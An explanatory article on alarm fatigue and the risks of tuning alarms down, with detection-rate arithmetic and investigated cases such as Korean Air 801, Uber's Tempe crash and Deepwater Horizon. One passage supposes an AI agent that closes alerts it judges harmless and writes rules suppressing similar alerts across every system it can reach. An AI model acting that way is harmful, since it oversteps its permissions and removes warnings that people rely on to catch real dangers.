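# Missed warnings after alarms are tuned down, and safeguards when AI agents do the tuning

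## Alarms, thresholds and the two kinds of error

An alarm is a signal meant to make a person look at something. Bedside monitors sound one when a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a chosen range, chemical plants sound one when a pressure or tank level does, and security software sends one (usually called an "alert") when network activity looks like an attack. Most alarms need no action. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, report that 80% to 99% of heart-monitor alarms are false or clinically insignificant. People who hear so many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or stop responding, so hospitals, plants and security teams keep looking for ways to reduce them.

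Tuning down means any change that makes an alarm less likely to reach a person. For example, a ward may widen a limit, a plant may add a few seconds' delay, or a security team may let software close alerts that nobody has read. Such changes usually remove noise, but they can also remove a warning that mattered, and accidents have followed. Nurses, engineers and analysts used to make these changes. Now the change may come from an AI agent, which is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools and acts towards a goal.

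### What the terms mean

The process industry standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm?* explains. A signal that requires no response is therefore not an alarm. In exida's view, plants become overloaded with alarms partly because they use the alarm display to pass on everything an operator might need to know.

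Most alarms sound when a measurement or computed score crosses a threshold that somebody chose. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the event the alarm is meant to detect is happening and whether the alarm sounds. OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists, uses the names from signal detection theory. A hit is an alarm during a real event, and a correct rejection is silence when there is no event. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no event, and a miss is a real event with no alarm. In practice, it is best to count a real event as a miss whenever no alarm reaches a person, whether the detector failed to detect it or a setting blocked the signal.

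Four rates describe these outcomes. Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful cases that raise one. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which a real event occurs. The false-alarm rate can be very different from the share of alarms that are false, though the two are easy to confuse. If real events are rare enough, almost all of a detector's alarms will be false even if it fires on only one uneventful case in a hundred.

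A nuisance alarm is one that calls for no action, whether it is true or false. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The true alarms included 168 for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm. Of those, 93% marked episodes too short to warrant treatment, so even a perfectly accurate detector would have produced these nuisance alarms.

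### One detector at three settings

Suppose a system scores 10,000 intervals a week, and 10 of them contain a real event. An interval might be a minute of one patient's heart trace or an hour of log-ins to one account. Scores for the uneventful intervals follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Scores for the eventful ones follow a bell curve of the same width, centred 3.97 standard deviations higher. The curves overlap a little, so some uneventful intervals score higher than some eventful ones, and no threshold separates the two groups completely.

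Write *t* for the threshold, in standard deviations above the uneventful average, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a point. Then:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(*t* − 3.97)

Raising *t* shrinks both. With the detector unchanged, there is no way to lower the first number and leave the second alone.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold *t* | False alarms a week | Sensitivity | Misses a week | Precision |
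|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | about 500 | 99% | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1% | 2.33 | about 100 | 95% | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | about 10 | 81% | 1.9 | 45% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% spares the staff about 400 false alarms a week but adds 0.4 missed events, so it removes roughly a thousand false alarms for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 0.1% removes only 90 more false alarms a week and adds another 1.4 misses, or about 65 false alarms removed for each extra miss. That ratio is some fifteen times worse, but the people on the ward or in the control room would have no sign of it, since both steps just look like a quieter week. Over a year, the misses come to about 5 at the 5% rate, 26 at 1% and nearly 100 at 0.1%. Where to stop depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which can't be read from the curves.

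Reducing one kind of error without increasing the other requires a better detector. In signal detection theory, the distance between the two curves is the discriminability index, *d′*. According to OpenAnesthesia, it depends on what the monitor measures and the technology it uses. If better sensors moved the curves from 3.97 to 5 standard deviations apart, the 0.1% setting would catch 97% of events instead of 81%.

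Real scores don't follow the bell curves exactly. Drew and colleagues mention that a patient brushing his teeth can set off the alarm for a stopped heart. A disturbance like that produces an extreme score in an uneventful interval, so the uneventful curve has a longer tail than in the model, and a modest rise in the threshold may remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. Raising the threshold still trades fewer false alarms for more missed events.

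### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

At the 5% setting, the detector catches 99% of real events and raises no alarm in 95% of uneventful intervals. In an average week, it still raises about 500 false alarms and only 10 real ones, so its precision is about 2%. Precision is this low because the base rate is low. There are 999 uneventful intervals for every eventful one, so false alarms in 5% of them far outnumber the real alarms.

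When an event is rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. People find this hard to see, even when they know the figures. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the standard example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

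Axelsson then applied this to computer security, imagining a small site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion touches about ten records, so he treated the records as 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches both and raises one false alarm a day, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises 100 false alarms a day, that share falls to about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The site's figures were assumptions, but the arithmetic holds for any site where attacks are rare. His claim about how people respond had weaker support. He had found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of industrial control rooms, from which he judged that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard, even the strictest setting in the table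 produces too many false alarms.

Real wards can be far worse than the example. Becker's Hospital Review reported on a children's hospital study in which researchers watched 551 hours of video and counted 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about one in 235, called for action.

The low base rate also makes silence look trustworthy, which matters more to anyone judging whether a change was safe. At the 0.1% setting, the detector misses almost one real event in five, yet 99.98% of its silent intervals contain no real event. If the alarm were switched off altogether, the figure would still be 99.9%. So a team that tunes an alarm down and sees nothing go wrong for a week has learned very little.

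### Warnings that sounded and warnings that could not

A warning can fail even when the detector works. It may sound among so many others that nobody acts on it, or a setting may stop it from sounding. Both failures happened to one patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in January 2010.

*Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) gives a hospital's own account of the death of an 89-year-old man recovering from abdominal surgery. At about 10:15 on the fourth morning after the operation, staff found him without a pulse and could not revive him. The central monitor had logged two alarms, first for low blood oxygen and then for low heart rate, which rang for a prolonged period before anyone came. Both used the same two-beep tone. The hospital's loudest signal, a three-beep crisis alarm for lethal rhythms, never sounded because it was turned off at the central station.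 The bedside monitor's volume was also off. The screens displayed a message that the rhythm alarms were off, but the nurses did not recognise it and believed that the system would always sound for a lethal rhythm.

Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm deaths for the *Boston Globe*, reported that the patient's heart rate fell over about 20 minutes. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages that scrolled across three hallway signs. Federal investigators, whom Drew and colleagues quote, concluded that the death was partly due to alarm fatigue, in which people exposed to many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or not at all. That conclusion rests on what nurses said afterwards, and Bryan and colleagues also listed other causes, including gaps in training on a monitoring system only eight months old. The low-heart-rate alarm had detected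 the fall, so any calculation of sensitivity would have counted it as a success.

The breach of Target, the American retailer, is the best-known case of missed warnings in computer security. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which its staff compiled from press and expert accounts, attackers entered the company's network on 12 November 2013. On 30 November they installed software for carrying stolen data out, and Target's intrusion-detection product, FireEye, raised urgent alerts. It raised more on 2 December, when the attackers installed new versions and began moving data out. FireEye could delete such software automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to and did not act on the alerts. The company learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December. By then the attackers had taken much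 of the data they would eventually steal, which included 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

Target's finance chief told the Senate that signs of the intrusion had reached the company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, and that security officials had evaluated them (Star Tribune, *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*). A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the team had judged that the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up", and said the company logs a "vast number" of events every week. The warning was therefore lost at triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation.

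The flood of alerts may have caused that decision, but this is less certain than many retellings suggest. The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff wrote that the team could have taken it for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but they did not establish that it was. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, instead blamed the company's incident response procedures. If he was right, fewer alerts would not have helped Target, though his own new firm sold an incident response product.

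Nobody has a good count of how often warnings fail in each way. The closest is Kowalczyk's review, with the safety organisation ECRI, of 216 reports of deaths involving monitor alarms in American hospitals between 2005 and mid-2010. In 49, the hospital said there had been no warning, but the monitor's own record showed that it had worked; often the volume was too low to hear. In 25, staff had silenced a sounding alarm, by accident or on purpose. In 40, the alarm did not sound, usually because staff had not programmed the monitor properly or turned it on. Only eight were attributed to a malfunction or design flaw. In nearly 100, the manufacturers could not work out what had happened. Most of the findings come from these manufacturers, who had an interest in clearing their machines.

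### The case for fewer alarms

The case for giving up some sensitivity to reduce alarm fatigue rests on some direct measurement as well as interviews after a death. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed a total of 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse took to come, or at least look through the door, when a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the general ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

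The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, so part of the delay may have other causes, such as a nurse having a demanding second patient. It is also hard to call the slow responses careless, because only 1.0% of alarms for clinical conditions on the ward, and 12.9% in intensive care, required action.

Staff who cannot stand the noise also silence or turn down alarms themselves. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Kowalczyk reported that hospital engineers had told the body that accredits American hospitals about staff disconnecting monitor speakers, taping over them and turning them down. If a hospital refuses to tune its alarms down, its nurses may therefore do it anyway, unevenly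 and without a record. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* describes a related problem in industry, the alarm flood, in which so many alarms go off together that nobody can pick out the important ones.

We can use the example of the 10,000 intervals to work out how much staff response must improve to make up for lost sensitivity. A real event gets help only if the alarm sounds and somebody acts on it, so the share of events that get help is sensitivity multiplied by the share of alarms that people act on. If staff act on 80% of alarms at the 5% setting, moving to 1% lowers sensitivity by four percentage points, and more patients get help only if staff then act on more than roughly 83% of alarms. That seems a small improvement to expect when four in five alarms have gone. For the further move to 0.1%, again starting from 80%, the response would have to reach 94%. This assumes that people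 are as likely to answer a real alarm as a false one, and each organisation would have to measure how much response improves when alarms fall. But it does suggest that the first big cut in a very noisy system is often worth making, and that the next one needs much better evidence.

### The forms that tuning down takes

There are at least seven ways to tune down an alarm. Changing the threshold is the most obvious, but several of the others leave it unchanged.

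- Raising the threshold, or widening the permitted range. Jacques and Williams describe a patient with chronic lung disease whose normal blood oxygen is 88%. Her clinician might lower the alarm limit to 80%, if that is the level at which he would step in.
- Adding an alarm delay, the time a condition must last before the alarm sounds. After a hospital complained about a monitor that reacted to the slightest change in a baby, Kowalczyk reported, General Electric altered the software so that hospitals could wait 5 to 15 seconds.
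- Narrowing the area that the detector watches, to fewer patients, rooms, machines or kinds of event. Massachusetts General tightened its standards for putting patients on monitors after the 2010 death.
- Capping the number of alarms. A worked example in *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) has a 20-bed unit where software scores every patient six times a day. If the staff will accept two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of the 120 scores may raise one. The threshold then follows from what the staff can bear, and how many real events it misses is a separate question.
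- Suppression, a setting that stops the system from showing or sending a detected condition to anyone. Plants have a temporary kind, shelving, which the OPC Foundation defines as a facility for an operator to keep a nuisance alarm off the display for a while. Engineers can also build suppression into the control logic in advance, a practice that ISA covers in its guidance on advanced alarm methods.
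- Changing who receives the alarm. Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, propose a router that sends only life-critical events straight to the phones of the staff on duty.
- Closing alerts automatically, so that software marks an alert as resolved before anybody reads it. The detector has fired and the log contains the alert, so measured sensitivity does not move, yet no person sees anything.

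It also matters who or what makes the change. A nurse who widens one patient's alarm limit can see that patient, and the change affects no one else. A fixed rule, such as "close every alert from this scanner", still applies after the circumstances that justified it have changed. A learning system adapts to the data it receives, and Axelsson had already warned that an attacker could gradually train a security detector to treat his activity as normal. An AI agent may do all of these things. Given the permissions, it can read an alert, judge it harmless, close it, and then write a rule that suppresses similar alerts across every system it can reach.

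Organisations try to contain such changes through change control, a set of rules on who may propose, approve, record and reverse a change to settings. Massachusetts General had no record of who had switched off the crisis alarm or when, and its investigators never found out. Until that morning, the staff had not known that anyone could switch it off.

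## Accidents after warnings were tuned down

In three accidents, official investigators recorded that someone had tuned down a warning or a safeguard to avoid false alarms. The accidents were an airliner's crash into a hill on the Pacific island of Guam, the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car in Arizona, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the two crashes, and the Coast Guard jointly investigated the explosion. The role of that change is clearest in the Guam crash and least clear in the rig explosion. On Guam, unlike at Massachusetts General, people in several government offices knew that a low-altitude warning for aircraft was almost entirely off, and inspectors had written it down. It still stayed that way for two and a half years, until the airliner crashed.

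### Korean Air 801, Guam, 1997

The minimum safe altitude warning is a program in air traffic controllers' radar system. It compares the altitude of each tracked aircraft with a terrain map, and alerts the controller by sight and sound when an aircraft drops below a preset safe altitude or is about to, so that the controller can warn the crew. Aircraft coming in to land have to fly low, so for them the program uses a sloping line beneath the normal descent path and alerts the controller when an aircraft drops below that line or is about to. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, installed the system at Guam in 1990. It covered a circle 55 nautical miles in radius around the island's approach radar.

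The system produced "what air traffic controllers believed to be numerous false alerts". In March 1993, FAA technicians prepared new settings that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. That left only a one-mile ring at the edge of the original 55-mile radius, which is about 3.6% of the original area ((55² − 54²) / 55²) and nowhere near the runway. The new settings removed every warning over the ground that landing aircraft cross, whereas a higher threshold would have removed some warnings across the whole area.

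According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at the FAA's Guam facility, regional office and Technical Center reportedly agreed to the change as a temporary measure until someone found a better solution to the nuisance alerts. No document records the agreement, and the FAA could not later give investigators the specific reasons for the change. An FAA order allowed staff to switch off such warnings temporarily but required them to send the air traffic directorate a brief written report when they did.

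The new settings took effect in February 1995. That July, an FAA team evaluating the facility reported that the warning system was operating but inhibited. Because the agency had no established policy for running the system, the evaluators listed this as an "informational" item, which nobody had to act on. They also wrote that a notice to pilots had gone out, but investigators could find no such notice. In February 1996 the FAA prepared a new version of the software and kept the 54-mile setting, a temporary measure written for the old version. A second evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention the setting, which was still in place.

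Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul with 254 people on board, approached Guam through rain on 6 August 1997. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway at a steady angle, had been out of service for a month. The crew therefore had to descend in steps, holding at set altitudes until they passed certain points. The captain became preoccupied with whether the glideslope was working and descended below two of those altitudes, 2,000 and 1,440 feet, too early. At 1:42 a.m. the aircraft hit high ground about three miles from the airport, and 228 people died.

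Investigators and FAA staff then simulated the flight with the warning system's original settings. The system gave its alert as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact. Flight 801 had already switched to the tower's radio frequency, and the tower had no working radar display for approaching aircraft, so the radar controller would have had to pass the warning to the tower controller, who would have had to pass it to the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough for the controllers to relay the warning and for the crew to avoid the hill.

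That conclusion assumes that the warning would have reached a controller who was not watching the flight. The radar controller still had a duty to monitor it, and one of his displays would have shown it nearly 800 feet too low at a key point on the approach. He said he was busy with other duties, but the transcripts show no activity from 21 seconds before the crash until 83 seconds after it. A second warning program, on his long-range radar display, was still working. It showed an alert six seconds before impact and kept it up for at least 29 seconds, but he did not act on it. That alert was only visual, whereas the one the FAA had blocked would also have made a sound, which he could have heard while looking elsewhere. The NTSB therefore had good grounds for judging that it would "likely" have alerted him.

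It is harder to know how the crew would have responded. According to the investigation's findings, reproduced by the FAA, the captain did not react properly to the ground proximity system's callouts or to the first officer's call to abandon the approach. A controller's warning at 1,700 feet would have come earlier in the descent and from outside the cockpit. That may have made it harder to ignore, but a simulation cannot determine whether it would have.

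The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor him. It found that the captain's fatigue and Korean Air's training contributed to those failures, and that the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning and failure to manage the system contributed to the accident. The NTSB also wrote that the FAA had missed two opportunities to correct the setting, at the 1995 and 1997 evaluations, and that correcting it could have prevented the crash.

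Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the warning to full coverage with adjusted settings and rechecked the system at its other sites. In October, Guam was still getting an average of 18 nuisance alerts a day, and staff were working to reduce them further. There was therefore a tolerable alternative to switching the system off, and the FAA produced it within three weeks of the fatal crash, although the temporary setting had been awaiting a replacement since 1993.

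### Uber's test car, Tempe, 2018

In a self-driving car, a detected hazard can trigger the brakes directly, so a false alarm can cause an emergency stop in traffic. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing such a system on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, in a modified Volvo XC90. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

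Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could also take control during that second, but received no signal that it had begun. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. If the danger remained after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard just to reduce the impact.

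The Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were also off, but for a different reason. Both shut down whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize between commands from two sources.

Uber designed this delay on purpose, whereas the FAA seems to have forgotten the setting at Guam. Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, but it had reason to doubt that protection. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used in-car video to identify 18 operators who had broken its rules on phone use. In the autumn of 2017, it also went from two people in each car to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed an operator using a phone.

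On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crosswalk. The car's log recorded the events that followed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the system classified her | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path, so no action |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Predicted to stay still |
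| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Predicted to stay still or to travel in the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Predicted to stay still, then to travel in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path and too late to steer around; suppression begins |
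| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | (no new classification) | Operator takes the wheel |

Most of the available time had passed before action suppression began. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but took 4.4 seconds to identify the danger. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Action suppression then used up most of the remaining 1.2 seconds.

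What could braking in that second have changed? As IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* points out, the car could still have braked hard to reduce the impact. The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much. The car covered about 22.3 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. From 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs nearly 27 metres to stop, so it would still have reached the point of impact. Its speed there would have been:

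√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph

The real car was doing 39 mph. But the estimate assumes that the brakes reached full strength at once. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full strength would have taken more than a second, and the car would have been doing between 30 and 35 mph at the point of impact. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been doing about 23 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little. Most of the benefit also depended on braking that built up faster and a system that braked hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision.

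The Volvo equipment might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its emergency braking came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the simulations the slowing car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line, and it had a commercial interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, staged the encounter on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

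An alert at the start of that second would probably not have saved the pedestrian. A second gives a person very little time to look up, understand the scene and act, though an automatic brake can respond well within it. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds. She looked up roughly one second before the collision and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system did alert her at the start of the second, but in the log the alert comes a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

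The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. It also cited weak state oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while, by its account, impaired. It did not list action suppression as a cause or contributing factor. In their analysis, the investigators accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. They objected to combining the delay with a design that ruled out hard braking once a crash was unavoidable, and said in a formal finding that ruling it out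 had increased the risks of testing on public roads.

Uber afterwards shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect each time, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the delay had been pointless, because Uber was now driving at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, on a one-mile loop, and had rewritten how the software tracks people. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better detector, which made the delay less necessary.

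### Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico, 2010

Drilling rigs carry gas detectors because gas escaping from a well can form an explosive cloud. When a detector on the Deepwater Horizon found gas, it set off lights and sounds at three control stations. The staff there could send someone to investigate, and they were responsible for sounding the general alarm for the whole crew by hand.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) includes testimony from the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, that it was standard practice to set some detectors to "inhibited". In that mode, a detector still reported gas to the control panel, but no alarm sounded. The purpose was to stop false alarms from waking the crew at night, which was reasonable because tired workers are also a hazard on a rig.

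If Williams's account is right, the rig's top managers knew about the practice. Claims Journal (2010) reported that he told a federal panel the managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning". Beahm, writing for the legal website FindLaw, quotes him as saying he had found the setting about a year earlier and was told it came "from the [offshore installation manager] down". The PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) also dates the change to a year before the explosion. The chief electrician was also told that an automatic system for cutting electrical power when ventilation safeguards failed had been "in bypass for five years", and the rest of the company's fleet supposedly ran the same way.

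The maritime website gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* disputed this version. It argued that "inhibited", on this make of control system, meant only that automatic responses were off. By its account, the alarm still sounded for the people on watch, two of whom were on the bridge, but did not automatically wake everyone else. The article denied that the aim was to let people sleep, but considered preventing false alarms from making people indifferent a good enough reason to inhibit the alarm. Both accounts agree that a gas reading reached the control panel, but they differ on whether it made a sound there. The U.S. Coast Guard relied on the testimony of the technician responsible for the rig's electronics, while gCaptain argued from how such systems work. The difference matters because a silent line on a crowded panel is much easier to miss than an audible alarm.

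At about 9:50 p.m. on 20 April 2010, mud and gas burst from the well onto the drill floor, and two explosions followed. Eleven workers died, all last seen by other crew members on or near the drill floor or by the mud pumps. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, but nobody there shut down the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas. The company had given the crew no training or procedure for deciding when to shut them down. The crew also failed to sound the general alarm after two detectors had gone off, as the rig's procedure required. Since people who could have acted were warned of the gas, it is unclear whether the inhibited detectors removed any warning that would have changed the outcome. A rig-wide alarm might have given some of the eleven time to get clear, though this is a guess.

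The U.S. Coast Guard therefore blamed the setting less directly than the investigators at Guam did. In the Coast Guard's account, the disaster began with the failure to prevent the well from blowing out. It listed bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdowns, poorly maintained electrical equipment and a lack of training among many deficiencies that had made it harder for the crew to prevent or limit the damage. It treated the inhibited alarms mostly as evidence of a poor safety culture at Transocean, the company that ran the rig.

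An audit seven months earlier had found two flammable gas detectors and seven fire detection devices out of order. It also found a panel in the drillers' cabin displaying faults and overrides that had disabled the system, which the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about. Silencing some detectors on purpose also makes it easy to overlook others that are silent because they are broken.

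### What the accidents share and where they differ

The probable cause at Guam and Tempe lay with the crew or the operator, but the warning settings still mattered, because warnings like these exist to catch mistakes that people have already made. Suppose that on one approach in a million the crew makes a descent error that would cause a crash, and that a warning prevents eight out of ten of these crashes. Switching the warning off raises the accident rate from 0.2 to 1 per million approaches. That is five times as many crashes, even though the crews fly as well as before and an investigator would be right to name crew error as the probable cause of each one.

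All three organisations left people as the remaining protection: a flight crew and a controller, a driver, and the watch on the bridge. This protection may be much worse than usual when the alarm would have been needed, because an alert person would probably not have needed it. The captain of flight 801 had remarked that he was sleepy, and the driver in Tempe was looking at her phone. People who decide on such a change are likely to assume that the protection will work as well as it usually does.

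Raising a threshold normally removes the weakest signals first and keeps the strongest, but none of these changes worked that way. At Guam, the system stayed silent whether an aircraft was barely too low or 800 feet too low. Uber's rule let gentle braking go ahead as normal and delayed braking only for the hazards that needed it hardest. A reviewer can check a proposed change for this problem by asking what the system would do in the most extreme case it could plausibly meet.

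The accidents differ in how much warning the change cost, how long it had been in force, and how heavily the investigators weighed it.

| | Guam | Tempe | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the change removed | All approach-radar alerts within 54 nautical miles | Emergency braking, for one second | The sound of certain gas alarms |
| Time in force | 30 months | Part of the software's design | About a year or more, by testimony |
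| Time lost | About 64 seconds | 1 second | None established |
| Place in the official findings | Contributed to the accident | Criticised in the analysis; absent from the probable cause | One of many deficiencies |

Guam is the strongest evidence that tuning down an alarm can lead to deaths, because investigators could simulate the flight with the old settings and measure how much warning the crew had lost. Ordinary administration would also have helped most there. An expiry date on the temporary setting, or a rule that an inspector who finds a safety warning switched off must get an answer, might have led staff to restore the system before the August 1997 crash. Neither measure would have helped in Tempe, where the delay was working as its designers intended. Somebody there needed to test the delay together with the braking limits and a distracted operator, because each looked more defensible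 alone.

The 2023 derailment of a Norfolk Southern freight train at East Palestine, Ohio, does not belong with these cases. It raises the question of where an alarm threshold should have been set, rather than whether someone had turned down a working alarm. The railroads had developed trackside detectors to measure the temperature of wheel bearings, without guidance on when the detectors should trigger an alarm. Fortune (2024) reported that after the derailment the six biggest railroads agreed to stop any train with a bearing more than 170 degrees Fahrenheit above the surrounding air. Norfolk Southern was already using that figure, so the new standard would apparently have changed nothing.

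We also can't learn from accidents how often tuning down warnings does harm, because investigators study the changes that preceded a disaster, not the suppressed alarms that were never needed. Guam went 30 months without a crash under a setting that left the airport's approaches uncovered. To find out what a setting misses before an accident happens, someone has to check the cases it excludes, as U.S. Bank did when it sampled transactions that fell below the cut-off created by its caps on alerts.

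## Cutting alarms without losing real ones

The FAA could have dealt with Guam's nuisance alerts without blocking almost the whole warning system, and nearly anyone with a noisy alarm has similar options. Some cost far fewer real warnings than others, so it makes sense to try them in roughly this order:

1. Repair the sensors and electrodes.
2. Merge duplicate alarms.
3. Remove alarms that call for no action.
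4. Require a second sign of trouble before the alarm sounds.
5. Fit the limits to the patient, or to what the plant is doing.
6. Add a deadband (a margin that stops an alarm flickering on and off) or a delay.
7. Move the threshold for everyone.

Repair comes first because it improves the detector, and moving the threshold comes last because it only trades false alarms for misses. Most of the measures in between use information that a single reading lacks, such as what is normal for this patient or how long the condition has lasted. The order is only a rule of thumb, because researchers have mostly tested one or two of these measures at a time, and merging two alarms carelessly can lose more real alarms than changing a threshold carefully.

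### Repairing the signal

*Harm From Alarm Fatigue* (Pelter and Drew, 2015) analyses the death of a 54-year-old man admitted to hospital with chest pain. His heart monitor sounded alarms all night for "low voltage" and a stopped heart. The nurse and the doctor checked him, found him well, and silenced every alarm on the monitor. When someone next checked on him, about four hours later, he was dead.

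The monitor had probably failed to count his heartbeats because the electrical signal from the electrodes it was using was too weak. Pelter and Drew argue that the staff should have checked his full heart tracing, which records the signal from 12 angles, for a stronger signal and switched the monitor to it. That might have stopped the false alarms while leaving the monitor able to detect a real cardiac arrest. In Drew's San Francisco study, one patient with similarly weak signals produced 5,725 of the 12,671 rhythm alarms that the nurses reviewed. Moving one electrode on the patient's chest would probably have prevented most of that patient's alarms.

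Routine upkeep has weaker support than fixing a known fault. *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) describes a month-long trial in which nurses in one neuroscience intensive care unit prepared patients' skin with fine abrasive paper and applied fresh, high-quality electrodes every day, while a second unit carried on as usual. Alarms for disconnected electrodes rose slightly in both units. Alarms for electrical interference fell by similar amounts in both, and the share of critical rhythm alarms that were false did not improve. The nurses followed the routine about 85% of the time, so poor compliance probably doesn't fully explain the result. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) notes that other hospitals have reported fewer technical alarms after similar routines, but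 those hospitals usually changed several things at once.

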